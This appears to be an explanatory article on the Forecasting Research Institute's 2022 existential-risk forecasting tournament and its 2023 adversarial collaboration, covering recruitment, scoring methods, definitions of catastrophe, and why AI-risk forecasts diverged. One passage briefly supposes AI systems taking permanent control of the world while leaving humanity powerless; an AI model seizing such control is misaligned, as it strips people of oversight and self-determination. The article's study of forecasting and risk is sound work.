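# The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the adversarial collaboration between AI risk skeptics and concerned experts

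## Who was asked, what they were asked, and why

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting contest about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and disease. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose president is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran it from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate prediction, and 80 experts on particular risks or on existential risk in general. The two groups disagreed most about AI, so in April and May 2023 FRI brought together 22 people with strongly opposed views on the subject for eight weeks of moderated argument. Psychologists call this format adversarial collaboration.

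Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that 11 of the 22 participants, the concerned group, finished with a median estimate of 20% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median among the other 11, the skeptic group, was 0.12%. All the concerned participants were domain experts, and nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. It is puzzling that the two medians still differed by a factor of more than 160 after the participants had spent two months reading and arguing about the same question.

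### Superforecasters and domain experts

In the 1980s Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts of the Cold War contradicted one another about how it was going. He began asking a widening range of specialists for predictions that events could confirm or refute. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that they did barely better than chance. Some people did much better, and in *Superforecasting* (2015) Tetlock and Dan Gardner described who they were and how they worked. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) recounts this history. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers had assembled a team of these better forecasters in the Good Judgment Project at the University of Pennsylvania. The magazine Luckbox credits the team with beating intelligence analysts who had access to classified data.

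Superforecasters' advantage over ordinary people is easy to overrate. FRI runs a standing test called ForecastBench, with an index on which a forecaster who is always certain and always right gets 100, and one who answers 50% to everything gets 50. Harford gives the typical superforecaster's score as 68.9 and the ordinary person's as 62.8. Someone who gave a 68.9% chance to each of a string of events that all happened would also score 68.9, which is much better than guessing but far from perfect foresight. The best specialised AI forecasters now reach 68.8, though on a different set of questions.

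Almost all of this record concerns the near future. Rosenberg and colleagues cite one large comparison of superforecasters with other entrants, in which the average question stayed open for 214 days. Most of the evidence on this kind of forecasting covers geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. Tetlock has also looked at longer spans. On some types of question, experts beat simple extrapolation from past frequencies over 25 years, but they were far less accurate than over two years. Nobody has a measured record over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100. Hadshar, in a post written with FRI, adds that there is little evidence that superforecasters' accuracy carries over to technical subjects such as AI, or to events unlike anything in the past.

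Superforecasters have made hundreds of predictions, seen the outcomes, and learned how often a plausible story about the future fails to come true. They look for a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, before they consider the details of a case. Hadshar thinks they may also be less prone to groupthink than specialists, although they too are a fairly small social circle and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

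Domain experts can know things that base rates don't capture, such as how engineers build and train AI systems, which failures they have already seen in the laboratory, and which obstacles are fundamental and which will soon be overcome. This knowledge matters most when a trend is about to change. The skeptics openly acknowledged the gaps in their expertise. One of them, asked to forecast the price of computing power, told the group that the question was completely outside their expertise and invited corrections.

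Few experts have ever had their probabilities scored. People who think a danger is slight also seldom make a career of studying it, so a panel of specialists in a risk will probably lean towards worry. In the discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), one reader quotes tournament figures showing that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, against 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists try to direct money and careers to where these do the most good, and many of them rank AI among the gravest dangers. FRI found the concerned group for the collaboration through the same network, on the recommendation of people in the movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. In these samples, technical knowledge therefore largely overlaps with membership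 of one intellectual community, and comparing experts with superforecasters cannot cleanly separate the two.

### Probabilities that nobody can check in time

A forecast of "20% by 2100" expresses a degree of belief, because the twenty-first century happens only once and has no long-run frequency, unlike rolls of a die. One can read the forecast as a betting rate. Someone who believes it should be indifferent between the two sides of a bet at four to one against. An observer can check whether a forecaster is well calibrated by counting how many of the predicted events happen. If the forecaster gives 20% to each of a hundred different events, about twenty of them should happen.

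Forecasting tournaments turn that counting into a score. The usual one, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

(*p* − *o*)²

A lower score is better, and organisers average scores over many questions. A score on one question is weak evidence of accuracy. If there is no existential catastrophe by 2100, the skeptics' median forecast will score almost exactly zero and the concerned group's will score 0.04. But the concerned group's median of 20% still gave this outcome a probability of 0.80, compared with 0.9988 for the skeptics' median, so it should shift the odds between the two forecasts by a factor of only 1.25 in the skeptics' favour. A catastrophe would shift the odds by a factor of about 167 the other way, but probably no one would be left to use that evidence. Waiting until 2100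 would therefore be slow and, in the most likely case on either group's view, not very informative.

The delay also changes how people forecast. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the tournament, suggests that forecasters look harder for confirming evidence as the risk of being embarrassed by the result falls. A forecaster whose question closes in 78 years has less reason to be careful than one whose question closes in six months.

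Very small probabilities are also hard to elicit reliably. In a survey of the general public connected with the tournament, respondents who answered in odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower. An FRI employee, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a weaker effect among tournament participants, since experts mostly arrived with settled views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect much weaker than a factor of a million could still be large. The exact value of 0.12% therefore deserves less trust than the fact that it is far below 20%.

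FRI tried a different workaround for the scoring problem in each study. In the tournament, it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. In the collaboration, it had participants look for events that could happen by 2030 and should change their estimates for 2100.

### Three definitions of disaster

The outcomes FRI asked about in the two studies differ enough that comparing the percentages directly would be misleading.

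| Study | Term | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament | Catastrophe | More than 10% of humans die within five years |
| Tournament | Extinction | Humanity dies out, or fewer than 5,000 people remain |
| Collaboration | Existential catastrophe | Humanity goes extinct, or suffers an "unrecoverable collapse": for at least a million unbroken years, starting before 2100, annual world output stays below $1 trillion in 2022 dollars or the population stays below 1 million |

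With eight billion people alive, the threshold for a catastrophe is about 800 million deaths. An epidemic that killed a billion people would therefore count as a catastrophe, though it would be far from causing extinction. The economic test for collapse is a permanent loss of about 99% of world output, which was around $100 trillion in 2022. The tournament and the collaboration also define their terms differently. If 3,000 people survived a disaster and their descendants repopulated the earth over the next few thousand years, the event would count as extinction under the tournament's rules but would not be an existential catastrophe under the collaboration's.

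Philosophers use the last term more broadly. According to the 2025 review *Extinction of the human species*, Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice*, defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects equating the term with human extinction, partly because humanity is bound to die out eventually.

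For AI, the most important difference between the broad definitions and FRI's is how they treat a future in which AI systems take permanent control of the world but leave eight billion people alive, fed and powerless. This could well be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition, but it is not one under the collaboration's, because humanity has not gone extinct and output has not collapsed. A participant could therefore consistently expect AI to take over and still give a low probability of existential catastrophe. FRI's narrower wording leaves this outcome out, but it makes the question easier to settle, since two people who disagree about what makes a future worth having can still agree on whether the population has fallen below a million.

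### Adversarial collaboration

The format of the 2023 study comes from Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist and Nobel laureate, and grew out of a disagreement with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman recalls that they found a visual effect and disagreed about the role of attention in it. They decided to settle the question by experiment. He would design a test, and she would agree in advance that a certain result would contradict her theory. The result would come in as he had predicted, but within minutes she would explain why it fitted her view after all. He did the same when she designed a test of his theory and the result went against him.

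Kahneman called this sudden cleverness a gain of 15 IQ points. In his account, people reason forward from their theory before an experiment, and they struggle to find the small amendment that would reconcile it with an unwelcome result. Once they know the result, they can work backwards to the amendment much more easily. They are sincere both when they agree to the test and when they later deny that it counts against their theory.

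Kahneman nevertheless proposed adversarial collaboration to replace what he called "angry science", the exchange of published critiques, replies and rejoinders in which each side caricatures the other and refutes the weakest argument in the caricature. In an adversarial collaboration, the two sides commit to doing joint research instead. (Latham and Locke had published something similar in 1988, but Kahneman did not know of it.) His hardest case was with Ralph Hertwig, over why people commit the conjunction fallacy, which is to judge two things together more probable than one of them alone. Kahneman held that people judge by resemblance to a type. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *Adversarial collaboration*, Hertwig's explanation was that they misread the word "and". Mellers acted as arbiter. The resulting protocol requires the arbiter to keep the records, and both sides to accept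 beforehand that the first study will be inconclusive and that each may then propose another.

Even if adversarial collaboration rarely changes minds, Kahneman thought it led to better-designed tests. Researchers left to themselves unknowingly choose experiments they expect to support their views, while an adversary pushes for the ones most likely to embarrass them. Kahneman and Gary Klein, who admired expert intuition, spent six or seven years working out three conditions under which people can trust it. They agreed on the conditions and became warm friends, but kept their opposite attitudes to experts.

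Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations how their projects had gone. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they had not, and 41% that it was complicated. None said that the results had favoured the opponent's view more than their own. All 29 had finished or nearly finished their projects, and the collaborations that collapsed probably went worse. Given these results, it is not surprising that a large gap remained after eight weeks of argument about AI.

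Tetlock had been thinking for years about combining adversarial collaboration with forecasting. When Open Philanthropy recommended a $500,000 grant for his work after the Good Judgment Project ended, one of the projects he was seeking money for was titled "Adversarial Collaboration Tournaments". He also co-wrote *Keep your enemies close* (2022), which argues for building the practice into peer review. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a procedure in which each side first shows that it can state the other's view fairly, and then both agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

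Psychologists can gather evidence by running an experiment, but nobody can run one on AI and extinction, so the 2023 study used forecasting questions instead. The participants searched for cruxes, which are questions, usually resolved by 2030, whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. Kahneman's remark about 15 IQ points is a reason for caution, because someone in 2023 may sincerely name an event that would change their mind and, when it happens, find an excellent reason why it should not.

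### A field that argues mostly with itself

AI safety researchers often disagree, but mostly with people who share their basic assumptions. Two of them can argue for years about which training method would make a powerful system safe without having to show that an unsafe one could kill everyone, because neither disputes it.

Peter McCluskey, who took part in the tournament, said he had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate on AI risk takes place, that he had largely forgotten there were intelligent people who considered recent AI advances hype. He was not ready to argue with them. Rosenberg and colleagues note that other readers of the tournament's results suspected instead that the superforecasters had never properly taken in the case for worry.

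*There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that outsiders can find it hard to see where the two sides disagree, and suggested that such a collaboration could show each side its blind spots. One commenter doubted that it would happen, because hardly any skeptic would care enough to learn the arguments and answer them well. FRI's tournament partly addressed that objection by offering payments for persuasive reasoning, which gave superforecasters a reason to work through a literature they might otherwise have ignored and to write down where they found it unconvincing.

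Superforecasters' objections can help identify premises that safety researchers seldom have to defend, but they can also mislead. A superforecaster may not accept a step because the argument for it is weak or because they haven't read the argument, and a failure to persuade looks much the same in both cases.

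## The 2022 tournament: paid debate between forecasters and experts

In the summer of 2021 Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger, later FRI's research director, applied for a grant to run a large tournament on threats to humanity. Ord had published *The Precipice* the year before, with a table of his personal estimates, and people kept citing the table because there were few alternatives. Karger recalls in Rodriguez and Harris's *#200* (2024), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he found a few think-tank reports and a hasty survey from a conference, but nobody who had asked a large group about all the main risks together. Existing estimates of the danger from AI were also hard to compare, because some people meant extinction and others meant only that AI would have bad effects. The organisers spent about six months writing definitions.

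### Recruitment and the four stages

To find experts, FRI wrote to university departments, company laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. About 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted them by publications and work history, a third settled disagreements, and FRI offered places to those with the most expertise. The superforecasters came through Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project.

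Karger calls the experts a convenience sample. They were people willing to spend four months on the project, and it is unclear exactly which larger population they represent. He suspects that some of the most worried specialists stayed away because they were busy trying to reduce the risks. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't join because they thought the experts were wrong. Each group may therefore be missing some of its more extreme members.

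Published accounts differ on the size of the two groups. Hadshar reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the medians in the same post are based on answers from 88 superforecasters, so the two figures must be swapped. The experts were 32 AI specialists, 15 generalists on long-run risks, 12 biological risk specialists, 12 nuclear risk specialists, and nine climate specialists, for a total of 80.

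Everyone had to answer the core questions about catastrophe and extinction, and each person also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, on topics such as spending on the largest AI training run. Many questions required forecasts for several dates, which is probably why FRI counts 172 questions in its later review of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

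Participants went through four stages on an online platform:

1. Each person forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. FRI formed teams of superforecasters and separate teams of experts, with the experts' fields mixed together. Team members discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
3. FRI combined these teams, so that superforecasters and experts now had to argue with each other.
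4. Each team looked at another team's forecasts and reasoning, and its members could revise once more.

Participants explained their forecasts in writing at every stage, producing more than five million words. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash. In the second stage, all the voters came from the writer's own group, so someone could win a prize by stating the team's existing view well. Experts and superforecasters could win each other's votes only in the third stage.

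FRI set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 on questions that would resolve soon enough, and calculated the bonuses with a proper scoring rule. Under a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they really believe. FRI needed a different method for rewarding forecasts about 2100.

### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Three months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, partly because good short-run stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. FRI's substitute was reciprocal scoring, a method that Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, had tested the year before. An organiser divides forecasters with good track records into two independent teams and asks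 each person to predict the median forecast of the other team. If *f* is the prediction and *m* is the other team's median, the error is

(*f* − *m*)²

and a smaller error earns a larger prize. Suppose the other team's median for some disaster is 2%. A forecaster who predicted 3% missed by one percentage point and one who predicted 10% missed by eight, so the second has a squared error 64 times as large. Nobody has to wait for the disaster to happen or fail to happen.

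Rewarding forecasters for matching each other's answers does not obviously lead them towards the truth. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, predicting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. A lazy answer is zero, a quick search suggests 100 million, and serious modelling suggests 500 million. They win a prize only if all three answers match. If all three say zero, none of them can gain by switching alone, so the lazy answer is as stable as the careful one. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and believe that everyone who does it will reach the same number, their best strategy is to do it too, and 500 million becomes the only stable answer.

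FRI built the tournament around a subject on which careful people were reaching very different numbers, though on many questions it is reasonable to expect them to agree. If superforecasters are scored on predicting the AI experts' answers, one who thinks the experts exaggerate the danger will do best by predicting an exaggerated number. Karger and colleagues anticipated this problem, and their remedy was to choose forecasters with such good records that nobody would expect them to be biased. That remedy is available for superforecasters, but few of the AI experts had any forecasting record.

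Karger and colleagues discuss two other weaknesses. People might leave out information they think the other team lacks. Large teams help because if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the probability that all 50 miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. People might also be lazy, which the organisers can discourage by making contributions visible to teammates and awarding prizes for good explanations.

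The evidence for the method comes from much shorter-term questions. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,500 members of the public to three conditions. One group forecast without a reward for accuracy, another earned money under a proper scoring rule, and the third earned money for predicting what a set of superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unpaid one. In a second study, panels of superforecasters predicted one another's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19, and the panels largely converged. These results are encouraging, but neither study can show that the method works for forecasts 78 years ahead.

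Tournament participants gave three answers to each long-run question: their own belief, a prediction of the superforecasters' answer, and a prediction of the experts' answer. FRI paid for accuracy only on the two predictions, but Karger says the tournament report concentrates on people's own beliefs. Hadshar lists financial incentives among the advantages of these forecasts over earlier surveys, but for the headline numbers on 2100 that advantage is at most indirect. People who had to think hard about what others would say may also have thought harder about their own view.

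Participants with better reciprocal scores were less worried on average, both overall and within each group. The top fifth of superforecasters by this measure, 16 people, gave a median probability of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave 0.24%. Hadshar suggests that if people who are better at predicting other forecasters are also more accurate about the world, these lower estimates deserve extra weight.

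There are reasons to give these results little weight. Superforecasters led because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, whom many of them had been talking to for years. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Scoring by squared error can also favour people who are less worried. Suppose that forecasters tend to assume others think as they do, and that the true median is 0.38%. A prediction of 0.001% is too low by a factor of 380, while a prediction of 3% is too high by a factor of only eight. Yet the higher prediction has a squared error almost 50 times as large, because it misses by about 2.6 percentage points and the lower one by less than 0.4.

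### The gap on AI and on other risks

The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave 2.13%. For extinction, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The table also gives the forecasts for other causes. "Experts" here means specialists in each risk, except in the rows for all causes, which cover all experts.

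| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 9.9 | 5.6 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 11 | 2.2 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 0.5 | 7.4 |
| Extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.0043% | close to 0 | 0.9 |
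| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 5 | 6 |

In percentage points, the two groups disagreed most about AI. Their gap on AI catastrophe was about ten points, and no other single cause came near that. Forecasting Research Institute staff reported that the groups were closest on the risk of nuclear war. The case for treating AI as special is weaker in ratios, since nuclear experts gave extinction about seven times the superforecasters' probability and AI experts about eight times. The ratio matters to someone multiplying the probability by the number of lives at stake, because the two groups' expected death tolls will differ by that factor. Someone who wants to keep the risk of catastrophe below 5% will care more about the gap in points, since the superforecasters think the risk is already below that threshold and the experts think it is far above it.

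Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause mass death. They put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 4%, almost twice their figure for AI, and the chance of a catastrophe from natural and engineered pathogens together at 1.8%. But a nuclear war or an epidemic would probably leave survivors, and they rated AI the most likely cause of extinction. Their extinction figure for AI was about five times the figure for nuclear war and about 30 times the 0.012% for pathogens. The pathogen numbers come from a separate survey after the tournament, because FRI's funders worried that months of written argument about how a disease could kill everyone might give someone ideas for an attack.

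The agreement between forecasters and experts on asteroids and similar causes suggests that experts don't simply inflate their answers whenever a probability is small. Karger thinks the two groups arrive at much the same answer when both can rely on a physical record, which goes back millions of years for these causes but doesn't exist for AI.

Participants who gave high forecasts for AI risk also tended to give high forecasts for biological and nuclear risks. Karger thinks these forecasts reflect a common belief about whether the world is fragile or resilient. The pattern could also come from temperament, or from a view that AI will make the other dangers worse, and he says the tournament doesn't show which explanation is right.

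The ratio between the groups' forecasts was also much larger for nearer dates. For extinction from AI by 2030, experts gave 0.02% and superforecasters 0.0001%, a factor of 200. For 2050 the medians were 1.1% and 0.03%, a factor of about 37, and for 2100 the factor was eight. Superforecasters thought extinction from AI within eight years was close to impossible, but were less sure what several decades of progress might bring.

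Experts expected advanced AI, defined by a long list of capabilities, in 2046, and superforecasters expected it in 2060. Experts thought an AI system would have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters thought this would happen by 2050. The two groups disagreed more about how such systems would affect the world. AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, whereas superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

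A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI cheap and capable enough to replace all human labour or transform the economy as much as that would, would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Both groups thought AGI would make extinction a few times more likely, and most of the gap between them remained when they assumed the same date for its arrival. For extinction by 2200, the medians were closer, at 3% and 7%.

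The two groups disagreed less about how to allocate resources than one might expect from these numbers. FRI asked participants how they would spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risk, and how they would divide 100 new researchers among the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time. Superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when FRI asked them, at the end, to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks. Perhaps they thought AI was a smaller danger than nuclear war but a more neglected one.

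FRI also asked several hundred members of the public, whose medians were 2% for extinction from AI and 5% for extinction from any cause. These fall between the superforecasters' and the experts' answers, and Karger's first thought was that he hadn't needed to recruit either group. When a later question asked the same members of the public for odds and listed eight or ten rare events with their true probabilities, their median for extinction from AI fell to one in 30 million. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number still on it. Many of these respondents probably meant "very unlikely" and had no particular number in mind. Nobody has run the same test on the experts or the superforecasters.

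### Four months with little movement

Between the first and last stages, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap narrowed from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. This was one of the few questions on which FRI found any convergence.

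Both groups' medians fell, and the gap narrowed because the experts' median fell further. The superforecasters therefore moved away from the experts' position, whereas their median should have risen if each side had partly persuaded the other. The experts may have found the superforecasters' objections convincing. Karger mentions another possibility, that news during those months about growing attention to AI safety reassured them.

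The change is statistically significant (*p* < 0.05), but Karger advises against relying on it. The calculation treats every forecast as independent, but the participants had spent months in teams reading one another's arguments. If one persuasive teammate moves six people, their changed forecasts are closer to one observation than to six.

Dropout makes it harder to measure how much the forecasts moved. About 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The final medians for AI extinction include forecasts from 29 of the 32 AI experts. Unless AI experts dropped out much less often than the other experts, some of those forecasts must come from people who had already left and could no longer revise them. This would make the group look less willing to change its mind than it was. Karger accepts that dropout is a serious problem for measuring changes of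 mind. He worries less about the final numbers, because those who stayed changed so little and he thinks those who left would have changed even less. His claim about those who left is a guess, since nobody observed what they would have done.

### Were they looking for confirming evidence?

In their journal article on the tournament, Karger and colleagues try to explain why so few participants changed their forecasts. They argue that this would be puzzling if participants were ideal Bayesian reasoners, who revise each probability by exactly the amount that new evidence warrants. It is less puzzling if participants were looking for confirming evidence and expected no embarrassing result soon. Two findings fit this account. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried other participants were about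 the long run.

The first of these findings may be explainable without bias. If one person expects a quantity to grow by 3% a year and another expects 5%, their predictions differ by about 4% after two years, but after 78 years the second person's is four and a half times the first's. The gap widens even though neither person has changed their opinion or become careless about the later date. Karger makes a similar point in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris when he says that an exponential curve is very hard to tell from a flat line near its start.

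Sorting people by their answers also produces part of the pattern. In the comparison Karger describes there, FRI compared the third of participants who were most worried about AI with the third who were least worried. The most worried group was bound to look extreme on AI risk in 2100, because its members were selected for that worry. It is more interesting that the two groups gave similar answers to the short-run questions. They may have taken more care because those answers would soon be checked, or the questions may have had little to do with what divides them. Karger favours something like the second explanation in the interview. A person's forecast of spending on the largest training run in 2024 depends on budgets and chips, while their forecast of AI risk in 2100 depends on whether institutions will cope with machines that nobody has built. The later scores don't help to choose between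 the explanations, since FRI found no correlation between accuracy on resolved questions and beliefs about existential risk.

Growth rates don't explain as well why the worried participants overestimated others' worry. People commonly assume that others think as they do, which is partly reasonable, since the fact that an argument convinced one careful person is some evidence that it will convince others. The worried participants may also have judged general opinion from an unusual set of acquaintances. Many of the experts moved in effective altruist circles, where high estimates are common, and a person there can misjudge general opinion even without looking for confirmation. And because probabilities can't go below zero, a worried forecaster has much more room to overestimate, in percentage points, than an unworried one has to underestimate.

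Even ideal Bayesians might not have converged. If both groups hear an argument and agree that it should double the odds of extinction, the experts move from 3% to 5.8% and the superforecasters from 0.38% to 0.76%. Both have updated correctly, but the ratio between their estimates has barely changed. To converge, they would have to disagree about the strength of particular arguments and then correct one another, or treat the other side's opinion as evidence. Neither group had much reason to defer to the other's opinion, because the superforecasters could point out that the experts had no forecasting record, and the experts could reply that the superforecasters had no record on AI.

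Confirmation-seeking is still a plausible part of the explanation, since psychologists have found it in many other settings. But it should affect both sides, and a superforecaster who gives AI extinction by 2030 one chance in a million is as safe from embarrassment as an expert who gives 10% by 2100. A better test would have everyone answer the same long-run questions, with only some participants expecting their reasoning to be judged early. If Karger and colleagues are right, those who don't expect this should end up further apart. The tournament had no such comparison, so its data fit their explanation but could also reflect different starting assumptions that people applied honestly.

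### Participants' and reviewers' objections

Participants' views may also have moved so little because they weren't really talking to each other. Damien Laird, a participant, described how engagement flagged. Others gave similar accounts in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One spent about 90 minutes on a single first forecast about pandemics, then waited more than a week for comments and had forgotten the details by then. This participant's dozen teammates were mostly anonymous, and their notes seemed hastily written. Another participant kept wanting to set up calls and doubted that anyone changes their mind about something this complicated in a comment thread.

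One participant pointed out that the timing made things worse. By the time superforecasters and experts met, they had been taking part for months, and FRI no longer required them to post on the forum. But the participant thought other causes mattered more, including experts' tendency to overrate the danger, superforecasters' tendency to underrate it, and loyalty to one's team.

Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, agrees that their quality varied. He says some were excellent and others felt like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In one recurring exchange, an expert would cite Ord's estimates, a superforecaster would answer that these were one philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and the discussion would stall. But Karger also says that critics can always ask for more hours of engagement, and that no earlier project had got as many hours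 out of experts on these questions. FRI's data partly support him, because even the most active participants rarely changed their minds. If lack of effort were the main reason people kept their views, the most active should have moved more than the others. However, the most active participants may also have been the most committed to their views, and writing one's own case takes a different kind of effort from understanding someone else's.

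Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, doubted that the superforecasters had absorbed the arguments for worry. In the reciprocal scoring, superforecasters predicted the experts' numbers about as well as the experts did, so they at least knew what the other side believed. But they could have known the experts' numbers without being able to reconstruct the arguments behind them, and FRI did not test whether participants could do so. Alexander's objection is the one that the 2023 collaboration, with its smaller groups and moderators, could address most directly.

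Peter McCluskey complained that the participants had too little machine-learning expertise. There were 32 AI experts, and the expert sample included well-published researchers from leading industrial and academic laboratories. But McCluskey saw only his own teams. Experts from five fields were spread across the teams, so a superforecaster might well have argued about AI for weeks without meeting anyone who had trained a large model, which would weaken the debate even if the sample as a whole were adequate. Karger concedes that the recruitment was somewhat ad hoc, and that the experts were younger than the word "expert" suggests and closer to effective altruism than he would have liked. He would now prefer to sample from a defined list, as researchers do when they survey people who have published computer science papers.

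One reader of the announcement suspected a subtler kind of selection. Superforecasters forecast as a hobby, so joining a long tournament is more normal for them than for busy academics. The academics who agree to join may be unusually open to unconventional ideas, including the idea that AI could end humanity. The reader proposed giving everyone a personality test and recruiting a comparison group of academics from unrelated fields, but FRI did neither. Karger is somewhat reassured that his experts' estimates resemble those in earlier expert surveys, although the same kind of person may well have answered those too.

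Another commenter noticed that Samotsvety, a team of forecasters, and Metaculus, a public forecasting site, both gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, and that both had done very well in a contest run by Alexander. Metaculus's estimate for extinction by 2100 was about 1.9%, five times the superforecasters' median of 0.38% and not far below the AI experts' median. The commenter admitted that this was a tiny sample and that the groups overlap socially with the people who worry about AI. Still, these estimates suggest that a good forecasting record need not lead to a number as low as the superforecasters'. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on the tournament's own resolved questions.

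The Unjournal (2024), an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, published reviews of FRI's original report. After the journal article appeared, The Unjournal's staff used the AI model Claude to compare the two versions with the reviewers' suggestions. According to Claude's comparison, some changes might reflect the reviews, but FRI had not taken up several of the larger requests, including more statistical metrics and inference. The Unjournal added that the reviewers or Claude could be mistaken, or that the suggested changes might not have been warranted.

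FRI published 95% confidence intervals around the groups' medians. These intervals describe how precisely the study measured the opinion of the typical group member, but they are often misread as describing uncertainty about the risk itself. For total extinction risk, the upper end was only two to five times the lower end, which one reader found surprisingly narrow for so uncertain a subject. The interval would be just as narrow if every superforecaster were wrong in the same direction, or if each of them privately thought the true risk could be anywhere between one in a million and one in ten.

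Karger would now ask fewer questions and give the arguments more structure. In the tournament, nobody was assigned to notice when two people were stuck and help them find out why.

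## The 2023 collaboration: eight weeks of moderated exchange

Critics of the tournament suspected that so few people changed their minds because the debate was shallow and the advocates were weak. FRI designed the collaboration partly to test this. The project focused on one risk instead of many, and FRI selected 22 participants, paid them by the hour and gave them moderators. If shallow debate had kept people from changing their minds, eight weeks of moderated discussion should have brought the two groups noticeably closer.

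### Choosing the participants

For the skeptic group, FRI looked for tournament participants who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1%, explained their forecasts well and been good to work with. It recruited the concerned group differently because some critics doubted that the tournament's experts were the best advocates for concern about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy suggested the first names. FRI then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalists who knew the field, including people at the research organisations Rethink Priorities and Epoch. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, Open Philanthropy's staff had recommended or approved the domain experts in this group, several of whom also had good public records on short-run forecasts.

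The foundation that paid for the debate therefore helped choose the concerned group. This is understandable, since FRI wanted able advocates and a funder of AI safety research is likely to know who they are. But the group's median reflects the views of people whom one funder thought would argue well, so it is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe.

Some participants' opening forecasts fell outside their group's cut-off. Two skeptics opened above 1%, at 3% and 1.5%, perhaps because the question now also covered an unrecoverable collapse. FRI expected the concerned participants to open above 10%, but three opened at 10%, 9% and 4%. By the end, the most worried skeptic was at 2% and the least worried concerned participant was at 2.4%, so these two were closer to each other than either was to anyone in their own group. Many members of the skeptic group also described themselves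 as concerned about advanced AI. One of them, whom FRI gave the alias Gus, wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

### Reading, forum threads and calls

The main activities ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023. To prepare, the skeptics read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, and other material on AI risk that the foundation's staff recommended. Most of them also attended three one-hour question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, the British government's research agency ARIA, and Open Philanthropy. The concerned group had less to read, evidently because FRI was more worried that the skeptics had missed something. The skeptics' extra preparation addresses Alexander's complaint about the tournament, but it does less to address the opposite complaint, that the experts had spent too little time with thoughtful people who disagreed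 with them.

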